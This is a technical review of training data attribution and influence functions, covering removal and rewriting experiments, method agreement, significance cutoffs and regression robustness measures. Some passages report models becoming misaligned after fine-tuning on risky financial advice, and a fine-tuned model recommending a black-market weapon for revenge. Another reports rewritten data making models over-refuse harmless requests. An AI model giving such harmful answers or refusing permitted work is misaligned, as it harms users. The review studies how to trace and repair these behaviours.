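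Removal has worked much less well in fine-tuned models. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing the top-scoring examples was usually no better than removing random ones. They used adapters to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and refusing harmful requests. They scored the examples with EK-FAC, methods based on activations, and a language model that read and graded every example. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% and trained the model again.

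Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. Removing the top-scoring 10% of examples did not affect the model's tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid, although fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained similar wording. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not make the model use bold text in fewer answers either.

The scores may not be at fault. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, it still developed all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. They suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant in earlier training, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brings this out. If so, the fine-tuning data contained no small set of responsible examples for any method to find.

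They also ran a test where the source of the behaviour was known, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
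|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than activation similarity did, but removing the examples it chose left twice as many misaligned answers. Methods can therefore rank differently depending on whether we count the examples they find from the right source or measure the effect of removing their choices. Removing EK-FAC's choices worked little better than removing random examples, even though EK-FAC took the most computation. Scores aimed at a concept may do better, since *Concept Influence* reports that they worked best in removal tests on four similar datasets.

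### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly answer the negative results. They argue that a removal test can fail either because the scores picked the wrong examples or because removal is a poor way to change the behaviour. To separate these explanations, they kept the selected examples the same and varied what they did to them.

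The main behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then took two sets of examples, the 2.5% scored as most helpful to abstention and the 2.5% scored as most harmful to it. In different training runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers, either to decline politely or to encourage the model to respond.

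Deleting or doubling training examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and giving them other weights didn't help. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions after Luo and colleagues rewrote answers to encourage this.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples |
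|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

In every model, rewriting the examples chosen by influence had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, influence also beat other ways of choosing examples, including TRAK, gradient similarity and a probe trained to recognise unanswerable questions. However, the models became somewhat too cautious. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on which group of examples was rewritten.

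A smaller experiment on safety refusals gave similar results, with a worse side effect. Rewriting answers to encourage refusal improved several safety scores but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Luo and colleagues make a good case that the scores find useful places to edit. But influence functions are meant to predict the effects of changing an example's weight, as deleting or doubling it does, and those predictions mostly failed. Rewriting an example replaces its gradient with a different one, so the success of rewriting doesn't support the original estimate. The scores can therefore help someone repair a dataset even if they don't identify the examples that caused the model's present behaviour.

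### Do the methods agree with one another?

When no retraining result is available, people sometimes check one attribution method against another. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) write that similarity takes less computation than influence, but people believe influence is more accurate. If the two gave nearly the same rankings, there would be little reason to calculate the gradients used for influence.

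Earlier comparisons, such as the language-model attribution benchmark DATE-LM (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), mostly measured how well each method performs on practical tasks. DATE-LM includes a fact-tracing dataset with altered documents that make the right source harder to find. Two methods can get the same average score on such a benchmark and still choose different examples for most queries.

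Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, therefore compared the methods' scores directly. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and applied 12 methods to 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

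Methods of different types mostly disagreed. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, and this pattern varied little between models. When Schoenegger and Roth examined individual cases, they found that BM25 often matched documents because they contained the same standard instructions. Gradient methods more often grouped documents that called for similar behaviour, such as refusing a request or admitting that information was missing. The researchers conclude that anyone who needs a faster substitute for a method should choose one of the same type.

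Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether methods agree on pairs of documents. For each query, they trained a simple classifier to predict which of two documents one method would rank higher, using only the difference between another method's scores for them. This worked well in both directions between gradient methods with and without the Hessian, even though their average rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents.

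A less reassuring explanation is that the classifier can learn, for each query, that a high score from one method goes with a *low* score from the other. Two methods that rank the documents in opposite orders would then predict each other perfectly. An accuracy of 75% on pairs could mean a Kendall's tau of either 0.5 or −0.5. If the correlations are positive for some queries and negative for others, they can average close to zero while the predictions remain accurate. The methods would then often disagree about which documents are helpful and which are harmful.

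Even different ways of calculating the same method can rank examples quite differently while being about equally good at finding relevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had rank correlations of at least 0.97 when both were applied in the same way. But when they simplified the queries' gradients to process many queries at once, the correlation with the other versions fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. The simplified version's precision in finding relevant sentences was still at most 6 percentage points below the best.

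## How large must a score be to count as influential?

There is no general cutoff. Influence scores rank training examples but don't show where the influential ones end. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* gives the example of a top-ten list in which only the first three matter. Researchers have proposed several ways to set a cutoff, each defining a large influence differently. The most rigorous method works only for linear regression.

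Sometimes the cutoff is obvious. In Koh and Liang's hospital model, trained on about 20,000 patients, the four young children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. The three children who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards the wrong prediction, and the fourth, who had not returned, pushed it away. But Koh and Liang had created this gap by removing the other 20 children from the training data.

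When the scores decline gradually, researchers often choose a round number of top examples instead of a cutoff score. Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, studied a model that predicts the spectra of distant planets for the Ariel space telescope. They marked the ten most influential of roughly 6,800 training examples on a map and compared the top 50 with the query.

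### Why the top of a list always looks impressive

If a million scores were pure noise from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), the largest should be about 4.9 and the tenth largest about 4.3. A single random score would exceed 4.9 only about once in two million draws, so the top ten all look unusually high unless the reader remembers that they were picked from a million. A cutoff would have to be 5.3 for noise to cross it in only one out of twenty such searches.

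The cutoff of 5.3 also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In linear regression, an influence score is proportional to a feature value times a residual. If both are independent and standard normal, their product also has a standard deviation of 1, but the largest of a million products is about 12. A cutoff of 5.3 would then flag hundreds of examples from noise alone.

Measures of how concentrated influence is in a few examples also need a baseline. *STRIDE* reports the share of total absolute influence that belongs to the top tenth of examples, but this share would be 26% even if the scores were normally distributed noise.

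Some researchers compare an attribution method's list of training examples with randomly chosen ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures how much each set shifts a language model's probability of producing the query sentence. The lists from every attribution method had more effect than the random examples. This is good evidence that the lists as a whole beat chance, but a list with three influential examples and seven irrelevant ones could pass the same test.

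Which examples fall above a cutoff can also depend on the choice of queries. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares influence scores for two selections of harmful prompts and finds a rank correlation of 0.86. The two top-50 lists shared 40 entries, so changing the prompts replaced a fifth of the list even though the overall rankings were similar.

### Rules of thumb from regression

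Statisticians have used cutoffs for decades, most famously for Cook's distance. It measures how much all the model's predictions change when one point i is removed:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\hat y_j - \hat y_j^{(-i)}\right)^2}{p \cdot \text{MSE}}$$

Here ŷ_j is the prediction for point j, the superscript (−i) marks the prediction of a model fitted without point i, and p is the number of parameters. MSE is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p.

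One common rule flags a point if its Cook's distance, D, is above 1, and another if D is above 4/n, where n is the number of data points. The two rules can disagree badly in large datasets. In well-behaved data D averages about 1/n, so the 4/n rule flags points with more than about four times the average influence, even if none of them matters much. The D > 1 rule compares the change from removing a point with the uncertainty of the fit, and it rarely flags anything in a large, well-behaved dataset.

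In the newborn model, MSE is 0.7 and removing the 5 kg baby changes all five predictions by 0.35 kg, so Cook's distance is 5 × 0.35² / 0.7 = 0.875. This is above the 4/n cutoff of 0.8 but below the cutoff of 1. The 2.8 kg baby has a Cook's distance of only 0.29, below both cutoffs, although removing it has the largest effect on the loss for the 3.2 kg query. Cook's distance adds up changes in predictions over the whole dataset, so it can be low for an example that matters mainly for one query.

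A related rule flags a point if removing it changes a single coefficient by more than 2/√n standard errors. According to Konrad and Kuschnig, this threshold is about right for a point chosen at random but unsuitable for the most influential one. Roughly one ordinary point in twenty exceeds it, so the rule would flag about 1,000 of 20,000 harmless points.

### Comparing an effect with the variation between training runs

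For neural networks, it is natural to require that an example's effect be distinguishable from the random differences between training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh tested this with small image networks in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023). For each training image, they trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, and took five snapshots from the end of each run. They used a t-test, which compares an average effect with its random variation, to check whether the image's effect on each test image differed from zero.

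The table shows the average p-values for 150 handwritten digits and 500 colour photos. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect is zero.

| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out effect | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Digits | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Photos | Starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 |
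| Photos | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 |

Most effects were indistinguishable from noise when the starting parameters varied. Effects were also noisier in larger networks. When only the batches varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects on the digits rose from 0.025 in a two-layer network to 0.370 in a three-layer one and 0.786 in a transformer. Nguyen and colleagues still found some pairs of training and test images with consistent effects, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

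If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5. The averages of 0.692 and 0.786 are higher, so the test seems miscalibrated, and its results are more useful for comparing noise levels than for deciding which effects are real. Even a well-calibrated test at the usual 5% level would flag about 6,750 of the 135,000 pairs of training and test digits if every true effect were zero.

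A significant effect can also be tiny. When only the batches varied, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on every test digit, so nearly the whole training set would count as influential by this criterion. A stable score isn't necessarily correct. When the starting parameters varied, scores from a method that measures the angle between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while the leave-one-out effects they were supposed to estimate had an average of 0.331. Nguyen and colleagues call such scores overconfident.

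### The smallest set that changes the answer

Another way to judge influence is to find how many examples someone would have to remove to change the conclusion. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) developed this approach for economics, where the conclusion might be that a policy raises incomes. Checking every set of examples is impractical even for small datasets. With 400 observations there are over a billion sets of four, and checking them at one second each would take more than 33 years.

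They use influence scores as a shortcut:

1. Calculate each observation's influence on the quantity of interest, such as an estimated effect.
2. Sort the observations by how strongly removing them would push the quantity towards the opposite conclusion.
3. Add up the scores from the top of the list until the total is large enough to change the conclusion.
4. Remove those observations and run the analysis again to check.

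If the conclusion changes in step 4, that proves a set of this size is enough to change it, however rough the scores were. Otherwise, another set of the same size might still change it.

In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same measure to comparisons of gene activity between cells. It notes that the approximation gets worse as more cells are removed, but that this matters less because a conclusion that takes many removals to overturn is not a concern.

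A small decisive set need not contain any errors or outliers. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. Removing the highest 1% of the measurements lowers the mean by about 0.027, which makes it negative. More data would not help, because removing the highest 1% would still lower the mean by about the same amount. Broderick and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to a low signal-to-noise ratio, which standard errors don't capture.

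Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, applied the idea to individual predictions. For regularised logistic regression models on five text classification tasks, they searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip each prediction. Their better method finds a set, updates the parameters as if that set had been removed, and then looks for a smaller set within it. The table shows the results with text features from the language model BERT.

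| Task | Predictions with a set found | Predictions that flipped after retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Tweets | 90% | 68% | 569 |

A very small set of training examples can help explain a prediction if removing them would change it. In one case, a model that used word counts misclassified a film review as negative, and removing a single training review would have corrected the error. The two reviews shared little beyond the words "sex" and "drugs". Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions. They also found that some confident predictions depended on fairly small sets, so the size of the set provides information beyond the model's predicted probability.

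But the set's size describes how fragile the prediction is, not how influential each training example is. It is hard to call any one member of a 300-example set influential, and Yang and colleagues point out that several different sets may each be enough to flip the same prediction.

### Why greedy searches miss the best set

These methods build a set by taking the highest scores first, an approach known as a greedy search. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that many attribution methods select examples this way and so ignore interactions between them. The following regression through the origin shows how that can go wrong:

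| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The slope is 0.14, and the aim is to raise it as much as possible by removing two points. Removing the point at y = −3 raises it to 0.29, while removing one of the two points at x = 3 raises it only to 0.23. A greedy search therefore removes the point at y = −3 first and then one of the points at x = 3, which brings the slope to 0.50. Removing both points at x = 3 would have raised it to 0.75, but the search misses this pair because when only one of them is removed, the other still keeps the slope low.

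Hu and colleagues proved that three kinds of greedy search can fail in linear regression. Sorting by influence score doesn't account for leverage, and correcting the scores for leverage still doesn't account for interactions. An adaptive search refits the model after every removal and rescores the remaining points. It handles many interactions but can't undo an early mistake. In the example, all three choose the wrong pair.

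Adaptive searches are still better in practice. Hu and colleagues compared them with one-pass searches on data about concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, using linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. The adaptive search found sets with a larger average effect in every case, but it requires a new fit or a new approximation for each example removed.

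For one coefficient in a linear regression, an exact search is now fast. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the exact effect of removing a set S. When the aim is to raise the slope, it is

$$\text{change} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{T - \sum_{i \in S} c_i}, \qquad w_i = -x_i r_i, \quad c_i = x_i^2$$

where r_i is the residual of point i and T is the sum of all the c_i. Their algorithm gives each point the score w_i + ηc_i, where η starts at zero. It takes the k highest-scoring points, sets η to the change that removing them would cause, and repeats until the set stays the same.

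In the example, the algorithm picks the greedy pair in the first round, which changes the slope by 0.36. With η at 0.36, the point at y = −3 scores 3.5 and the points at x = 3 score 4.5 each, so the algorithm switches to the best pair in the second round. It picks that pair again in the third round, and the search ends. The algorithm can reverse its first choice because the extra term raises a point's score to account for the curvature lost when that point is removed.

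Finding the most influential 100,000 of a million observations took less than 0.2 seconds. Konrad and Kuschnig applied the method to seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one. Removing 15 observations was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect in every trial, and removing one was enough in two of them. Greedy searches often came close to the maximum effect but chose different observations.

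### Testing whether the largest influence is excessive

Finding the most influential set doesn't settle whether its influence is unusual, since every dataset has one. In their earlier paper, *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig work out how large the *maximum* influence should be in ordinary data. They use extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random numbers much as the bell curve describes their average. Influence has no upper limit, which leaves two possible distributions. The probability that the maximum stays below x is

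$$\underbrace{\exp\left(-e^{-(x-a)/b}\right)}_{\text{Gumbel}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\exp\left(-\left(\frac{x-a}{b}\right)^{-\xi}\right)}_{\text{Fréchet}}$$

where a sets the location and b the scale. They differ in how often they produce huge values. Under a Gumbel distribution, a maximum 14 scale units above a is about 1,100 times rarer than one 7 units above it. Under a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 3, it is only 8 times rarer.

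The distribution of the maximum influence depends on the size of the set and the tails of the data (how often extreme values occur). If the set has a fixed size and either the features or the residuals have heavy tails, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, and the heavier tail determines ξ. If both tails are light, it follows a Gumbel distribution. The maximum also follows a Gumbel distribution if the set grows with the dataset but makes up a shrinking share of it, because the extremes average out as long as their variance is finite.

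The test has three steps:

1. **Choose the distribution** from the size of the set and the estimated tails of the features and residuals.
2. **Estimate a and b.** Leave out the suspect set, divide the other data into M blocks, find the maximum influence in each block, and fit the distribution to these maxima. For a Gumbel distribution, add b log M to a, because the maximum for the full dataset is the largest of M block maxima.
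3. **Calculate the p-value**, the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value means that the influence is excessive.

Konrad and Kuschnig used the test on a disputed finding that rugged terrain helps African economies but not others. Removing the Seychelles, a small island nation, changed the estimated coefficient by 0.077. The fitted Gumbel distribution had a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004, so the change was about 14 scale units above the location, with a p-value below 0.001. The Seychelles therefore affects the finding far more than chance would explain, though this doesn't prove the finding false.

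The examples whose removal reverses a result are not always the ones with excessive influence. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 of them reversed the sign of one coefficient, from −0.041 to 0.112, but this change was within normal variation by the test's standard. Removing a different set of 17 moved the coefficient only to −0.022, yet that set's influence was excessive, with a p-value of 0.019. The 77 are more relevant to whether the conclusion is robust, while the 17 are a better place to start looking for bad data.

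The test covers only linear models fitted by least squares, with or without a penalty on large coefficients. The theory also assumes that features and residuals are independent. In practice, the blocks' maxima come from an adaptive greedy search. If the search misses the true maxima, the test underestimates the expected influence and gives too small a p-value. The exact algorithm could fix this where it applies. Trying several set sizes or coefficients also requires a correction for multiple tests.

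### What would carry over to deep networks

The main lesson also applies to neural networks: researchers should compare the top score with the top scores that chance would produce, not with a typical score. They could divide a language model's training data into blocks, take the largest score in each, and fit a Gumbel or Fréchet distribution. But this would test only whether a score is unusually large compared with other scores. Konrad and Kuschnig can test actual effects because they have an exact formula for them, but no such formula exists for neural networks.

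The scores' errors also vary from one example to the next. High-leverage examples tend to score too low, and Basu, Pope and Feizi found that scores agreed less with retraining further down the list. A score below the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that an example has no influence.

The spread of the true effects is just as hard to establish, because removing one example usually changes a large network less than a new random seed does. The effect of removing a group is easier to measure. A developer could retrain the model without the top 1,000 examples, then without the next 1,000 instead, and so on, using several seeds each time, and compare the results with those from removing random groups. The cutoff would be where the selected groups stop having more effect than the random ones. It would apply only to groups, and only to the model, kind of query and scoring method tested. Dai and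 colleagues compared the top 60,000 sentences with random groups in small language models, but did not test lower-ranked groups.

One way to test whether a high score is meaningful, without retraining, is to score text the model never saw. This is possible because the formula needs only a gradient. If the highest scores among a million unseen texts are as high as those among a million training texts, a high score is poor evidence that the model learned its answer from a particular text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because training reduces the loss on the texts it uses and so tends to shrink their gradients.

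## What kinds of example receive the highest scores?

The highest influence scores mostly belong to examples that the model fits badly, such as outliers, ambiguous cases and mislabelled data. The same examples often score highest for many different queries. This helps people find faults in a training set, but it makes the scores less useful for explaining individual predictions. Researchers have therefore tried rescaling the scores, or measuring influence on something other than the query's loss.

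### Why badly fitted examples come first

The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let x be an example's list of features, y its label and p the probability that the model gives to that label. With q for the query and z for the training example, Koh and Liang show that the influence score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\; y_q\, y_z\,(1 - p_q)(1 - p_z)\; x_q^\top H^{-1} x_z$$

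The factor 1 − p_z is 0.01 for an example whose label the model assigns a probability of 99%, and 0.9 for one whose label it assigns 10%. With the same features, the second example would score 90 times as high. When Koh and Liang left this factor out of the scores for their handwritten ones and sevens, many training images that should have scored close to zero got high scores.

Ambiguous examples also score highly. One training image in the set of dog and fish photos showed both animals. The network gave the image's label a probability of 77%, the lowest for any training image, while the next lowest was 90%. Koh and Liang changed this one image too slightly for a person to notice and retrained the network's top layer, which flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test photos of a dog.

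To see why the same examples recur, multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of the Hessian and call the result u. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\lVert u_q \rVert\,\lVert u_z \rVert \cos(u_q, u_z)$$

The query's length is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the training example's length and its angle to the query. An example with a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.1 outranks one with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.9, although the second points much closer to the query's direction. The newborn model has one parameter, so the cosine can only be 1 or −1, and the 5 kg baby has the largest score in absolute value for every query with a nonzero gradient. It is the most harmful example for babies lighter than 3.6 kg and the only helpful one for heavier babies.

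This helps with finding wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails, then ranked the emails by their influence on their own loss, which is proportional to the squared length of u. Checking emails in this order corrected the labels faster than checking them in order of highest loss or at random.

### Dividing by an example's overall effect

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, argue that a good explanation should affect the query without changing the rest of the model much. They limit how far the parameters may move and look for the example that can change the query's loss most within that limit. Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by about ε times the length of H⁻¹∇L(z), so an example with a large effect on the model can change its weight only a little before it reaches the limit. The result is an ordinary influence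 score divided by that length:

$$\frac{I(\text{query}, z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z) \rVert} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{I(\text{query}, z)}{\sqrt{I(z, z)}}$$

Here I is the influence score without the factor 1/n. The version on the right limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of the parameters. Both versions rank examples by a cosine, so the size of an example's gradient no longer matters. In the newborn model, the gradients differ only in size and sign, so every baby with a nonzero gradient gets the same score apart from its sign.

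Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images, using logistic regression for handwritten digits and a small neural network for CIFAR-10 photos. The table shows how many different training images ranked as most helpful, and the average probability the model gave to their labels.

| Method | Digits: different images | Digits: probability | Photos: different images | Photos: probability |
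|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| Limit on parameters | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| Limit on losses | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

They also removed each method's top digit for each of 100 queries and retrained. Removing the influence function's choice raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0086 for the rescaled version that limits losses and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour in pixels. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but removing the influence function's choice moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the rescaled version's choice. So for these digits, the rescaled scores found examples that affected the query nearly as much and everything else much less.

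In a network that predicts the language of a surname, the top influence scores for the Russian name Vasyukov belonged to Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, which are Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. The top rescaled scores belonged to names with similar spelling, Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov. Rescaling does not always act as a similarity search, however. For the CIFAR-10 network, at most 5.6% of the images selected by rescaled score were also among the nearest neighbours in pixels.

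Barshan and colleagues call the examples chosen with rescaling more intuitive, but they did not test this on users. Rescaling discards the information that exposes a wrong label, and they suggest that someone cleaning a dataset may want to see the lists with and without rescaling.

### Why influential examples are not prototypes

Surveys of explanation methods often group influence functions with prototypes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) defines prototypes as examples that represent a class, yet calls influence functions "another variant for building prototypes". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) still groups the two, describing prototype-based explanations as pointing to "representative or influential" training examples.

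The model in the RelatIF experiment assigned the labels of the most influential digits an average probability of only 17%, so these digits were poor representatives of their classes. Because both kinds of method show people training examples, someone may expect a typical seven, see a badly drawn one, and conclude that the model is broken.

MMD-critic, a method that does look for representative examples, works quite differently. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, so their method also selects "criticisms", which show what the prototypes miss. It uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two examples are similar. For n training examples x and m prototypes s, the mismatch between them is

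$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, s_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j)$$

The first term is fixed. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many training examples, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble one another. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, choosing the one that reduces the mismatch most. It then selects as criticisms the examples whose average similarity to the data differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes, with an extra term that favours variety. When Bodria and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, the criticisms included planes on white backgrounds and planes with unusual shapes. They inferred that most planes in the dataset are passenger aircraft photographed in the sky.

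MMD-critic needs neither a query nor a trained model. With a kernel based on pixels, it would pick the same images for any two models trained on the same data. An influence function picks examples by how they changed one model's parameters, and it picks different ones for different queries. Criticisms and influential examples can both be unusual, but they need not overlap. A plane on a white background may be a criticism, but it has little influence if the model classifies it confidently. An ordinary photo of a plane with the label "frog" can have a lot of influence, though its pixels would not make it a criticism.

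### How a dog can help recognise a fish

High-scoring examples can also be surprising when nothing is wrong with them. Photos of dogs, for example, helped Koh and Liang's neural network, Inception, recognise a photo of a fish. Inception had learned the distinctive look of a clownfish, while their support vector machine classified the same photo correctly by matching it to images with similar pixels.

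Koh and Liang trained only Inception's top layer, which makes it a logistic regression on fixed features. The formula for logistic regression explains how a dog image can help such a model recognise fish. Suppose the model has one feature and one weight, with fish labelled +1 and dogs −1. A fish with a feature value of 1 and a dog with a value of −1 have identical gradients, because the label and the feature affect the gradient only through their product. The dog therefore raises the weight exactly as much as the fish does, and removing it would make the model less sure of every fish with a positive value. The dog doesn't have to look like a fish to have this effect, because a two-class model learns what separates the classes.

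The dog's helpful score is therefore better explained by the model than by a flaw in the method. High leverage probably makes the score too small, because the data has more features than examples, but correcting for leverage would not reverse the direction of the parameter change. This conclusion is weaker for a network whose layers are all trained, because estimates there often disagree with retraining and a strange example could be an estimation error. The dog is still a poor explanation for someone who expects to see why the photo looks like a fish.

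### Do the top examples belong to the right class?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They reason that people will distrust a model if its prediction of "cat" seems to be based on a picture of a dog, so the top training example should at least have the class the model predicted. In a harder test, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top example came from the query's original class. The table shows average success rates over six datasets of images, text and tables.

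| Method | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Influence rescaled to a cosine | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |
| Distance between raw inputs | 62% | 64% |

Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions did worse than comparing the raw inputs by distance. They traced the failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which scored highest for queries from many classes. Raw-input distance failed a different test, though, because it ranks examples the same way for a trained model and one with random weights.

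The cosine of gradients gets a near-perfect score partly because its calculation uses the labels. In logistic regression, it equals the cosine between the two inputs times the cosine between the two errors, where an error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. An error is never positive for the example's own class and never negative for the other classes. The cosine between two errors is therefore at least zero when the examples have the same label, but it can be negative when the labels differ. This makes matching labels easier to find, so the harder test is more informative. On that test, the cosine's lead over rescaled influence was much smaller.

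A later comparison in *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the task. It repeated the class test and added two others. One measured how early deliberately mislabelled images appeared in a ranking of the training data. The other used a shortcut. The researchers put the same artificial mark on some training images of one class, then collected test images that the network assigned to that class because of the mark. For these test images, the top training example should be one of the marked images. All scores run from 0 to 1.

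| Test | Random guessing | Influence: digits, photos | Gradient similarity: digits, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 0.10 | 0.11, 0.84 | 0.98, 0.87 |
| Wrong labels | 0.50 | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.11, 0.28 |
| Marked images | 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.50 |

The gradient similarity here uses gradients of the model's raw class scores and divides by the length of the training example's gradient. It was worse than guessing at finding wrong labels, the task at which influence functions were best. The influence function's score of zero for marked images is more worrying, because people want explanations partly to uncover shortcuts like this one. This probably happens because a network that has learned the shortcut fits the marked images almost perfectly, so their gradients are tiny.

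The gap between digits and photos in the class test is harder to explain. Yolcu and colleagues calculated influence only for the last layer, and they suspect that the digit network's last layer had too few parameters. Results for digits can look better. Zhu and Cangelosi report that the top examples for a digit closely resembled it, and that those for a photo of a samosa were other golden-brown, triangular samosas. But these are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often the method finds such close matches.

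### Aiming at a concept instead of an output

Rescaling changes how a training example counts. Kowal and colleagues change the query's side of the formula in *Concept Influence*, which concerns language models. The loss on an answer covers every word in it, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation. They replace it with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let a(query) be the list of activations in one layer, and v a direction in that layer that tracks a trait such as "evil". The score is then

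$$-\frac{1}{n}\; \nabla \left(v^\top a(\text{query})\right)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthened the concept. The score still uses the training example's gradient, so an example with a very large gradient could still score highly for many concepts.

In one case, researchers asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge. Its answer recommended buying a weapon on the black market and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws. To see what the influential training text had in common, they grouped it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features that people can often name. Ordinary influence scores were highest for generic features such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while the concept scores were highest for slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories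 and criminality. Most of the influence measured by the concept scores for those features came from the harmful half of the training data.

The top concept feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature under ordinary influence. This ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss, so changing the units of either would change the ratio.

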